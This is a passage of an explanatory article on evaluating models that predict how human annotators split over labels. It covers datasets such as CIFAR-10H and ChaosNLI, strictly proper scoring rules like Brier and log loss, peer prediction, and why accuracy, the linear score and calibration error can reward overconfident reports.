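# Scoring predicted distributions of human annotator labels: when one sampled label is enough, and when it rewards misreporting

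## Disagreeing annotators and what a score compares

Much of the data used to train and test machine-learning models is labeled by annotators, people who look at an item, such as a photograph, a comment or a pair of sentences, and pick a label for it from a fixed list. Annotators often pick different labels for the same item, and the usual practice is to keep only the most frequent one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives a typical split for one language task, in which 62% of annotators chose one label, 25% another and 13% a third. Under the usual practice, the dataset records only the first label for that item.

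A developer can instead ask a model to predict the split, meaning the share of people who would give each answer. This prediction is hard to grade because evaluators rarely know the true shares. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) point out in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that most datasets supply a single label per item, and Kohli says that most benchmarks collect three to five. The evaluator therefore has to compare a whole distribution with one answer or a handful. Weather forecasters have long had the same difficulty, since they may forecast a 70% chance of rain but can only observe whether it rains or stays dry. They grade such forecasts with scoring rules, which also work for annotator labels, though the way people produce labels and the way datasets store them add complications that don't arise with rain.

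### Why annotators disagree

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace disagreement to ambiguous items, diverging interpretations and simple mistakes. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is ambiguous because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. Other disagreement comes from the annotators themselves. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator with medical knowledge marks a claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as true every time, while an annotator without that knowledge marks it false every time. In another, a tired or distracted annotator marks as false a claim they had earlier marked as true, that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

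If two annotators disagree about a claim about vitamin D, one of them is wrong, but a lasting disagreement about whether a comment is toxic may come from their values or background, and neither need be mistaken. Chew and colleagues allow for both cases with two versions of their statistical model. One gives each item a single correct label for all annotators, and the other lets the correct label differ from annotator to annotator.

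*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in annotation, the kind that remains when people give their best judgement. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all hold, and often they can. The term excludes errors caused by inattention. On this account, a majority vote makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but much less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic or which sense a word has in a sentence.

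Annotators' errors are distinct from genuine variation in principle but hard to separate from it in data. Plank lists this as an open problem, and counting votes alone does not solve it. This matters for prediction because a model that predicts how annotators will answer has to predict their errors as well as their opinions, unless someone has removed the errors first.

### Two datasets that keep the votes

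CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to label CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Each participant chose one of the ten labels for each of 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 answers per image would show very little disagreement.

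Even so, *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports a high degree of consensus on most of the images, and the most common confusions are predictable (dogs with cats, horses with deer, automobiles with trucks). Unanimity is less common. Singh and Pakrashi found that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the images, while the eight image classifiers they trained all agreed with one another on 83.5%.

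Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop*, describe an image on which annotators disagreed to an extreme degree. CIFAR-10 labels it as a deer, but the annotators' votes were scattered over almost every category and did not recover that label. They also describe a frog that nearly everybody recognised, except for two annotators who chose horse or deer. Those two may have misclicked or seen legs in the blur, but the votes are the same either way.

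The second dataset, ChaosNLI, covers natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct (*entailment*), definitely incorrect (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They did the same for 1,532 items from a related task, in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations, for a total of 464,500 labels. Each sentence pair already had five labels, and Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which only three of the five agreed. The amount of disagreement in ChaosNLI therefore doesn't show how often people disagree about sentence pairs in general.

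The annotation instructions and the one-label limit also affect the votes. ChaosNLI annotators were told to "just choose the best category" if they felt uncertain, and were warned that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. That gives them some reason to guess the expected answer instead of honestly reporting a minority reading. Both datasets also accept exactly one label per person per item, so an even split could come from two groups who were each confident in their answer, or from annotators who were all unsure and had to choose.

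### The label distribution and what stands in for it

One SNLI pair in ChaosNLI shows why the vocabulary must be exact. The context describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment.

| Term | Meaning | On the headphones item |
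|---|---|---|
| Annotator population | The people whose answers the evaluation is meant to represent, with a weight for each | For example, all workers who could pass ChaosNLI's screening, counted equally |
| Label distribution, $q$ | The share of the annotator population that would give each label | Unknown, but the 100 new votes suggest about 93% neutral, 7% entailment |
| Prediction, $p$ | The distribution over labels that the model reports | For example, 80% neutral, 15% entailment, 5% contradiction |
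| Sampled label | The answer of one annotator drawn at random from the population | Neutral about 93 times in 100 |
| Vote shares | The fractions of each label among the few annotators who answered | 60% entailment, 40% neutral, from the original five |
| Majority label | The most frequent answer among the annotators who answered | Entailment, from the original five |

An evaluator with only the original five votes could score a model against any of the last three rows, which favour different predictions. Scoring against the majority label rewards confidence in entailment, an answer that perhaps 7 people in 100 would give. Scoring against the vote shares rewards a 60/40 split. A fresh sampled label will most likely be neutral.

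The five annotators may have differed so much from the next hundred by chance. If the true share for entailment is 7%, five random annotators would produce three or more entailment votes only about 3 times in 1,000. But Nie and colleagues chose their SNLI pairs from roughly 10,000 by looking for narrow votes like this one, and a search that wide will turn up some accidents of that size. The two groups may also represent different populations, since the hundred had passed a screening that the five never took. In that case there are two label distributions, and the evaluator has to say which one the model is supposed to predict.

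This item is an extreme case of a common pattern. Nie and colleagues found that the new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of their SNLI pairs and 32% of their MNLI pairs. On one pair, about a person gliding under a parachute, the new votes split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so the pair has no majority label.

A hundred votes still give only an estimate of $q$, with a sampling error of a few percentage points, and some of the votes are mistakes. Nie and colleagues mixed in check items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and their screened annotators gave the expected answer on about 92% of them. An error rate near 8% is large enough to account for all seven entailment votes on the headphones item. But headphones usually do mean music, so those seven people may have chosen entailment deliberately, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

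### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes a prediction $p$ and an observed label $k$ and returns a number, written $S(p,k)$. Here that number is a *loss*, so lower is better; some authors flip the sign and call it a reward. The same prediction gets different losses from annotators who give different labels. Its *expected loss* is the average over the annotator population, calculated by multiplying the loss for each label by the share of people who would give that label and adding the results.

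A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label distribution, and nowhere else. In symbols,

$$\sum_k q_k\,S(q,k)\;<\;\sum_k q_k\,S(p,k)\qquad\text{for every } q \text{ and every } p\neq q.$$

The left side is the expected loss for predicting the true split, and the right side is the expected loss for any other prediction. The word "strictly" rules out ties between the two. A rule that is only *proper* allows ties, so a rule that gives every prediction the same loss is proper even though it can't be used to compare predictions.

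The *Brier loss* is a widely used strictly proper rule. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the observed label, summed over all classes, where the label is 1 for the class the annotator chose and 0 for the others.

### The 70/30 item

Suppose the item is an online comment and annotators are asked whether it is toxic. In the annotator population, 70% would say yes and 30% no, so $q = (0.7,\ 0.3)$. A model predicts exactly that, $p = (0.7,\ 0.3)$. The evaluator does not know $q$ and has only one person's answer.

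If that person says yes, the model's Brier loss is $(0.7-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 = 0.18$. If the person says no, it is $(0.7-0)^2 + (0.3-1)^2 = 0.98$. The expected loss is $0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.42$, which is above zero even though the prediction is perfect, because the annotators disagree.

Suppose a cruder model predicts yes with 100% certainty. Its loss is 0 whenever the sampled annotator says yes, so on seven draws out of ten it beats the model that has the split exactly right. On the other three its loss is 2, the largest possible Brier loss. With a strictly proper rule and an annotator drawn at random, reporting 70/30 still gives the lowest loss on average. If the evaluator uses the majority label instead, the crude prediction can be the better strategy.

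An evaluator might also want the score to show how sure a model is of its prediction. Suppose two models both report 70/30 for the comment. The first has strong evidence that the share of yes answers is very close to 70%. The second treats shares of 50% and 90% as equally likely and reports the average. The models differ in *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what $q$ is, as opposed to the disagreement among people that $q$ describes. This difference matters to a developer deciding where to spend money on more labels, because extra votes could improve the second model's estimate a good deal and the first's very little. A score based on one person's answer can't distinguish the two models, because they submitted the same prediction and so get the same loss whichever label arrives. Asking each model to report its uncertainty as well gives the evaluator something more to score,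 but single answers may not contain the information needed to score it.

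## Why one randomly drawn label is enough on average

One annotator's answer per item is enough to score predicted distributions on average. Suppose an evaluator picks one annotator at random for each item and scores the model against that person's answer with a strictly proper rule. The loss on that answer is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, which is lowest when the prediction equals the item's label distribution. Averaged over many items, the loss therefore favours a model that reports the true distributions, even though the evaluator never learns them.

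### One label as an estimate

Take one item and a prediction $p$, and let $K$ be the sampled label. The chance that $K$ turns out to be label $k$ is $q_k$, because $q_k$ is by definition the share of the population that would give that label. Averaging the loss over everyone the evaluator might have drawn therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(p,K)]\;=\;\sum_k \Pr(K=k)\,S(p,k)\;=\;\sum_k q_k\,S(p,k),$$

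and the right side is the expected loss. Statisticians call an estimate *unbiased* if its average over repeated draws equals the quantity it estimates. On the 70/30 comment, no single draw gives the honest report a Brier loss of 0.42, but the draws average out to it.

The mean loss over a whole test set is also an unbiased estimate of the mean expected loss, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. This is true even if how annotators split varies widely from item to item. If an item has five random labels, the evaluator can score the prediction against each and average the five losses, which estimates the item's expected loss with less noise than a single label would.

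One randomly drawn label is enough on average under two conditions. First, the annotator has to be drawn from the population that the evaluation is meant to represent, with the right weights. If only night-shift workers answer, the average loss estimates the expected loss under their label distribution. Second, the prediction can't depend on which label is drawn. A model that saw the test labels during training can score better than the true label distribution by repeating them.

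This holds only on average. On a single comment with a 70/30 split, a model that reports certainty in the majority label usually has a lower Brier loss than one that reports the true split. Over ten such comments, its chance of having the lower average loss falls to about 15%, and over a hundred it is below one in a thousand.

One label gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under any formula, including one that rewards misreporting. If the evaluator replaced the squared differences in the Brier loss with absolute differences, the expected loss would be 0.84 for reporting the true 70% and 0.60 for reporting certainty. One label would still estimate those values without bias, but the misreport would have the lower expected loss. The loss must also be strictly proper, which means that only reporting the true distribution minimizes its expected value.

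### What the expected loss contains

For the Brier loss, a few lines of algebra show where the minimum is. If the sampled label is $k$, expanding the squares gives

$$S(p,k)\;=\;\sum_j p_j^2\;-\;2p_k\;+\;1.$$

Only the middle term depends on the label, and averaging it over the population turns $p_k$ into $\sum_k q_k p_k$. Completing the square then gives

$$\sum_k q_k\,S(p,k)\;=\;\underbrace{\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{excess loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{1-\sum_k q_k^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

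The first part is the squared distance between the prediction and the label distribution. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, which proves that the Brier loss is strictly proper. The second part is the probability that two annotators drawn independently would give different labels. It measures how much people disagree about the item and doesn't depend on the prediction.

*Log loss*, the other common strictly proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. Its expected value splits in the same way:

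$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k\;=\;\underbrace{\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{excess loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\Big)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

The irreducible part is the *entropy* of $q$, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The excess part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that $\ln x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Setting $x=p_k/q_k$ and summing over the labels that people would actually give,

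$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\;=\;\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}\;\le\;\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\;\le\;0,$$

and both sides are equal only if $p_k=q_k$ for every label.

For the 70/30 comment, the two rules give these values:

| Reported chance of yes | Brier loss if yes | Brier loss if no | Expected Brier loss | Excess Brier loss | Expected log loss | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
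| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 | infinite | infinite |

The infinite entries come from the 30% of annotators who give an answer that the model called impossible.

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, prove that the expected loss of any proper scoring rule splits into these two parts. They call the excess part *epistemic loss*. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, split the same total into *Bayes risk* and *excess risk*. "Excess" is the safer word here because "epistemic" suggests a model's lack of knowledge, but a model that reports exactly 70% has zero excess loss even if it made a lucky guess.

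Kull and Flach give an example with eight instances of a two-class problem. Given the available features, the true probability of the first class is 1 for two instances and 0.5 for the other six. Two models both report 0.9 for the first four instances. For the last four, one reports 0.3 and the other 0.4. Their average Brier losses are 0.50 and 0.47. The irreducible loss is 0.375 for both, so their excess losses are 0.125 and 0.095, and the difference between the models is 0.03 in both total and excess loss.

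With one label per item, a real evaluator would see only each model's total loss. A loss of 0.50 could come from a poor model on easy items or a perfect model on items where annotators are evenly split. The difference of 0.03 between the models still reflects excess loss alone, because both face the same irreducible loss and it cancels. Single labels can therefore rank two models by excess loss without showing how large either model's excess loss is. For the Brier loss, a second random label per item would allow an estimate of that size, because the share of items on which two random annotators disagree is an unbiased estimate of the average irreducible loss.

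The cancellation requires both models to be scored on the same items. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same warning about weather forecasts, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Suppose 95% of annotators would call a second comment toxic and a model reports 80%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.14, a third of the expected loss for a perfect prediction on the 70/30 comment. If each developer could choose the test items, leaderboard rankings would mostly depend on how uncontroversial those items were.

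### Why some formulas work and others don't

The Brier loss and log loss belong to a large family of losses that share a simple geometric description. For a yes/no item, the irreducible Brier loss plotted against the share $a$ of people who would say yes forms an arch with height $2a(1-a)$, which is 0 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. A report of 90% corresponds to the straight line that touches the arch at 0.9. That line has height 0.02 at the right end, where everybody says yes, and 1.62 at the left end, where everybody says no. These are the two losses for a 90% report in the table above.

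A weighted average of the two ends of a straight line lies on the line. So if 70% of people would say yes, the expected loss for reporting 90% is the height of that report's line at 0.7, which is 0.50. The arch is 0.42 high there, so the excess loss is 0.08. Because the arch curves downward everywhere, each tangent line lies above it except at the point of contact. Only the tangent at 0.7 touches the arch at 0.7, so only a report of 70% brings the expected loss down to 0.42.

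The tangents of any other strictly concave curve (one that bends downward everywhere, with no straight stretches) also define a strictly proper rule. Apart from some technical conditions about infinite losses, every strictly proper rule arises this way. John McCarthy published the result for finite lists of outcomes in 1956, without a proof according to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*. Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. Their theorem uses convex functions because they treat scores as rewards rather than losses.

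Much of this literature is about incentives. Glenn Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest weather forecaster could not exploit, and textbooks still describe a strictly proper rule as one that rewards honesty. The math also holds when the forecaster doesn't care about the score, because under such a rule the true distribution has the best expected score whatever process produced the prediction. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) make this point in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* before scoring models' predicted distributions against single observed answers.

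### The objection that one-hot labels reward certainty

A sampled label enters the formula as a *one-hot* vector, with 1 for the label the annotator chose and 0 for the rest. The loss on that label is lowest when the prediction gives it all the probability. But the label is random, so a prediction should be judged by its average loss over the labels that might have been drawn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in response to what it describes as a common belief, that log loss on one-hot labels can only reward certainty.

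Whether the objection holds depends on how the evaluator got the label. Suppose the evaluator has a thousand comments, each with a 70/30 split between yes and no, asks a large panel about each one, and keeps the majority label. Practically every comment is labeled yes, and a model that reports 100% yes has a loss of 0 on those comments. The objection is correct in this case because the split determines the label, which makes the label a fixed function of the item.

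If the evaluator instead keeps one random annotator's answer for each comment, about 700 of the labels will be yes and 300 no, and nothing in the comments shows which are which. A model that always reports 100% yes gets a loss of 2 on each of the 300 no labels, or 0.60 on average over all the comments, while a model that reports 70% averages 0.42. The 70% report scores better even though these labels are one-hot, like the majority labels, and even if the evaluator drew each label only once and stored it in a file, provided the model has no access to the file.

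Mucsányi and colleagues show the same thing in training. They generate points on a plane from two overlapping clouds, label each point with the cloud it came from, and train a small neural network on these one-hot labels with log loss. Because they chose the clouds, they can calculate the true probability of each label at every location. The network's predictions almost exactly match those probabilities, including near the boundary, where the true value is close to 50%. Points there have neighbours with the opposite label, and the network is too small to memorise each one. The predictions are slightly off in the corners, where there are few training points.

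### Training on sampled labels

Photographs are a harder case than points on a plane, and the networks that classify them are large enough to memorise their training labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared several ways of training on the CIFAR-10H votes. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from scratch on 80% of the 10,000 images and held out the rest. Training lasted 200 *epochs*, or passes through the training images. They trained one version on each image's full vote shares. They trained another on a single label per image, redrawn from that image's vote shares at the start of every epoch, and a third on only the majority label.

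Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the first two methods have the same objective on average, which is the unbiasedness argument applied to log loss. They also calculate how much noise sampling adds to training. Each training step changes the network's raw outputs slightly to reduce the loss. The change depends on $p-q$ with the full vote shares and on $p-e_k$ with a sampled label, where $e_k$ is the one-hot vector. On average $p-e_k$ equals $p-q$, but its mean squared length is greater by $1-\sum_k q_k^2$, which is also the irreducible Brier loss. This extra noise is zero for images that everyone labels alike and largest where people disagree most.

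The held-out results, averaged over ten training runs, agree with the algebra:

| Labels used in training | Log loss on held-out images | Excess part of that loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled label, redrawn each epoch | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% |
| Full vote shares | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% |

The 0.005 difference between the first two rows is much smaller than the variation between runs. Training on majority labels lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point but raised the excess loss by more than 60%, so it harmed the predicted probabilities more than the choice of top label. The irreducible loss, which is the difference between the two loss columns, is about 0.154 in every row, as it should be for models evaluated on the same images.

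Gheibi and Ghazizadeh scored all the models against the full vote shares of the held-out images, so they tested sampled labels only in training. Only the proof supports using sampled labels for evaluation.

The researchers also simulated scarcer data by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per training image from the full vote shares. At all four sizes, three ways of training on one vote at a time each did better than training on the shares of the drawn votes. With five votes, the held-out log loss was 0.560 when labels were redrawn each epoch and 0.586 with vote shares. With ten votes, it was 0.549 and 0.579. The objectives are identical on average here too, so the advantage must come from how the network learns rather than from the objective.

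That evidence is weaker than the main comparison. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh made only five runs per setting, too few for any of the twelve differences to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, even if every run had agreed. The vote-share version also did worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), which suggests how noisy the figures are.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept each sampled label for longer than one epoch. The held-out log loss rose from 0.503 with a fresh draw every epoch to 0.546 when they kept labels for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. At 50 epochs per draw, each image had only four draws in the whole of training.

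As long as a training image keeps the same label, the network can overfit by memorising that label and predicting it with near certainty, which lowers its training loss. For the network, the label is then a fixed function of the image, so the objection about certainty applies after all. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the same risk for any finite dataset in which a flexible model sees one labelling per item.

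The network never trains on a held-out label, so the label is a random draw that had no influence on the prediction. The equation for the expected loss therefore holds whether the prediction is good or bad. If memorisation has taught a network to report 100% where the split is 70/30, its expected Brier loss on the held-out item is 0.60, compared with 0.42 for reporting the true split, so the overconfidence shows up in the average loss even with one label per item. Held-out labels lose this property if a developer trains on them, or uses them to pick the best of many models and then quotes the winner's loss on those same labels as if they were fresh.

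### What the best report depends on

As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote shares among the images before drawing labels, so an image of a frog might get its labels from the votes on a truck. The network's accuracy fell to 12%, barely better than chance, and its log loss rose to 2.297, compared with $\ln 10$, or about 2.303, for a model that gives each of ten categories a 10% chance. With shuffled votes, an image carries no information about its label, so the best available report is the average vote shares over all images, and the network ended up very close to it.

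The control is an extreme case of a general rule. Waghmare and Ziegel state as a theorem that a strictly proper score is lowest on average when the model reports the distribution of labels *given its input*. The evaluator may have in mind an item with more context than that input contains. Suppose the same words appear as a comment in two discussions. In one, 90% of annotators who read the discussion would call the comment toxic, and in the other 50% would. A model given only the words can't distinguish the two cases, so its best report is 70% for both, with an expected Brier loss of 0.42. A model that also gets the discussions can report 90% and 50%, which lowers the average loss to 0.34. The missing context therefore accounts for 0.08 of the first model's loss. If annotators see a whole thread and the model gets only one line of it, even a perfect model's score will include this kind of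 loss.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that is unsure about $q$, such as the one at the end of the previous section that treated shares of 50% and 90% as equally likely and reported 70%. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that the expected Brier score for a given report is linear in the true probability. Averaging that expected score over the possible values of $q$ therefore gives the expected score at their mean, so reporting the mean is best. This is true of every strictly proper rule, because the expected loss is always a $q$-weighted sum.

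Some models can't report the true distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a simple linear classifier on data with a curved boundary between the classes. Even with unlimited data, training such a model with a proper scoring rule can only lead it to the best prediction it is able to make, which may be badly off for particular items. Which prediction is best depends on the rule, because strictly proper rules all rank the true distribution first but can rank other predictions differently. Suppose a model can report only 50% or 90% for the 70/30 comment. Under the Brier loss the two reports tie at 0.50, while under log loss 50% is better, at 0.693 against 0.765. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences between rules persist even with infinite data.

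### Peer prediction

Economists used single random answers well before anyone applied them to language models or image classifiers. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) studied how to reward people for honest product reviews when there is no official answer to check them against. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because a customer who has a bad experience with a popular seller will still expect the next customer to have a good one, and so will earn more by hiding their own.

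*Peer prediction* turns each review into a forecast. A central system uses one reviewer's rating to update the probability of each rating another reviewer might give. It then scores that forecast against the actual rating from one other reviewer, the *reference rater*, which serves as the sampled label.

In one example of peer prediction, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. After a bad experience, a buyer should put the chance that the next person has a good one at 54%. If the system paid for agreement, this buyer would do better to report a good experience. Peer prediction instead converts the report into a forecast of the next person's experience and scores that forecast. Reporting the bad experience gives a 54% chance of a good one, while falsely reporting a good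 experience gives 71%. With log loss, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.69 and the false one 0.75, so the buyer does better to be honest even when expecting to be in the minority.

This works only if the reference rater is honest too, and Kong and colleagues explain that raters may have alternatives to honesty. In the same example, all the raters could agree to report a good experience no matter what happened. Each rater's log loss would then be 0.34, lower than the average of about 0.63 when everyone is honest, and no rater could gain by deviating alone. For two possible ratings, Kong and colleagues adjust the scoring rule and the payments so that raters earn the most when everyone is honest.

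An evaluator who scores a model against annotators' labels avoids the collusion problem as long as the annotators' pay doesn't depend on the model's loss. The evaluator still needs honest answers, because the best prediction matches the answers people actually give, including any guesses at what the employer expects.

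## Choosing the scoring rule

One randomly drawn label gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under any scoring rule, so which predictions do well depends on the rule. Under three common measures (accuracy, the average probability of the observed label, and calibration error), another report can score as well as the true label distribution or better. Only the true distribution gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule, but two such rules can rank the same pair of wrong predictions differently.

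### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's top label matches the observed label. On the 70/30 comment, models that report 51%, 70% and 99% yes all have the same top label, so each matches a random annotator 70% of the time, and no report does better. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper, because the true split gets the best expected score, but so does any other split with the same top label.

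Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, modify accuracy by weighting each error by how lopsided the annotators' vote was. With ten annotators, an error on a comment that split them 6 to 4 counts about a seventh as much as an error on a unanimous one. On a large collection of online comments, one simple toxicity classifier had an error rate of 5.3%, but its weighted error was only 1.8% of the maximum possible, so its errors fell mostly on comments that divided people. The weighting helps show which errors matter, but reports of 51% and 99% still get the same score.

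### The average probability of the observed label

An evaluator might instead average the probabilities that the model gave to the observed labels, with higher being better. On the 70/30 comment, reporting the true split scores $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ on average, while reporting 100% yes scores 0.70. The expected score for reporting a probability $p$ of yes is $0.3+0.4p$, which rises with $p$ and is highest at $p=1$. With more than two labels, the best report puts all the probability on the most common one.

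The linear score lacks the Brier loss's penalty for confidence. The Brier loss for label $k$ is $1-2p_k+\sum_j p_j^2$. The first two terms are the linear score with its sign flipped and its scale changed. The last term penalizes confidence regardless of which label is observed. It is 0.58 for a 70/30 report and 1 for a report of certainty.

The linear score is easy to mistake for a proper rule because it also improves with the probability given to the observed label. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) predicts how an expert would answer questions about which of two variables causes the other, and defines "two proper scoring rules" for these predictions. One is the Brier score, but the other is the average probability given to the correct answer, which is not proper. The mistake probably did little harm there, because the correct answers come from a reference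 graph rather than a randomly chosen expert, and the paper reports several other measures. If the labels were sampled from a divided population, the same score would favour overconfident models.

### Calibration error

A model is *calibrated* if its top label is right 70% of the time when it gives that label a probability of 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model departs from this. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by the probability of the top label and finds the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

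Suppose a test set has equal numbers of two kinds of comment. For the first kind, 95% of annotators would say yes, and for the second, 45%, so 70% of all sampled labels are yes. If a model reports 70% for every comment, all its predictions fall in one bin, where its average probability and its accuracy are both 70%. Its calibration error is zero, apart from sampling noise, even though it doesn't distinguish the two kinds. A model that reports the true 95% and 45% also has a calibration error of zero, but its Brier loss is 0.295, compared with 0.42 for the first model.

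Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard decomposition that explains this result. The expected loss under a proper rule equals miscalibration, minus the model's ability to discriminate between items, plus the uncertainty that remains if one knows only the overall base rates. Both models have zero miscalibration, and the uncertainty is 0.42 for both. The second model's lower loss comes entirely from its discrimination term of 0.125, which calibration error does not measure.

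Binning can also hide errors. If a model reports 62% where the true share is 78%, and 78% equally often where it is 62%, the errors cancel out in a bin from 60% to 80%. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) warn in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* that calibration error depends on the choice of bins and can severely understate miscalibration. They suggest asking a few annotators to rate how likely a statement is to be true. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, these ratings ranked five classifiers in the same order as the 100 votes per item did. But a rating reduces three labels to one number. On their scale, 0.2 could mean that everyone chose neutral, or that 20% chose entailment and 80% contradiction.

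Calibration error is misleading if the evaluator counts a top label as right only when it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, consider an ideal model that reports every item's vote shares exactly. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower because people disagree. On the 70/30 comment, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 30 percentage points, and a model can close it only by reporting 100% confidence in the majority label.

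On the same SNLI items, the ideal model has a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues trained on SNLI, has a seemingly better 0.14. Baan and colleagues then applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's predictions by a shared setting. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. RoBERTa made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

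The ideal model gets a poor result because it is scored against the majority label. If the evaluator instead drew one random annotator's label per item, the ideal model's top label would be right as often as the model predicted, and its calibration error would be zero. Calibration against sampled labels can therefore help diagnose overconfidence, but it can't rank models, because a model that always reports the base rates also gets a perfect result.

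As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the vote shares. They call it a proper scoring rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it does not correspond to one. With a single sampled label, the distance is $1-p_k$, which is again the linear score.

### Strictly proper rules

All the rules in this table are strictly proper. The last applies only to labels with a natural order, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

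| Rule | Loss when the observed label is $k$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\ln p_k$ | 0 to infinity |
| Brier loss | $1-2p_k+\sum_j p_j^2$ | 0 to 2 |
| Spherical loss | $1-p_k\big/\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$ | 0 to 1 |
| Ranked probability score | $\sum_{m=1}^{K-1}(P_m-O_m)^2$ | 0 to $K-1$ |

In the last row, $K$ is the number of labels and $P_m$ is the predicted probability that the label is at level $m$ or below. $O_m$ is 1 if the observed label is at level $m$ or below, and 0 otherwise.

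Log loss depends only on the probability of the observed label. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, apart from changes of scale, no other differentiable proper rule has this property. With two labels the property means little, because one probability determines the other. Suppose an annotator labels a sentence pair neutral. Model A predicted 50% neutral and 50% entailment, and model B predicted 49% neutral and 25.5% each for entailment and contradiction. Model A has the lower log loss (0.69 against 0.71), but model B has the lower Brier loss (0.39 against 0.50) because model A put all its remaining probability on one wrong label.

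The spherical loss fixes the linear score by dividing it by the length of the prediction vector. The expected value of $p_k/\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$ is the length of $q$ times the cosine of the angle between $p$ and $q$. It is highest when $p$ and $q$ point in the same direction, which two distributions do only if they are equal. Multiplying every reported number by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so the evaluator can score percentages that add up to 103 without rescaling them.

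### When proper rules disagree

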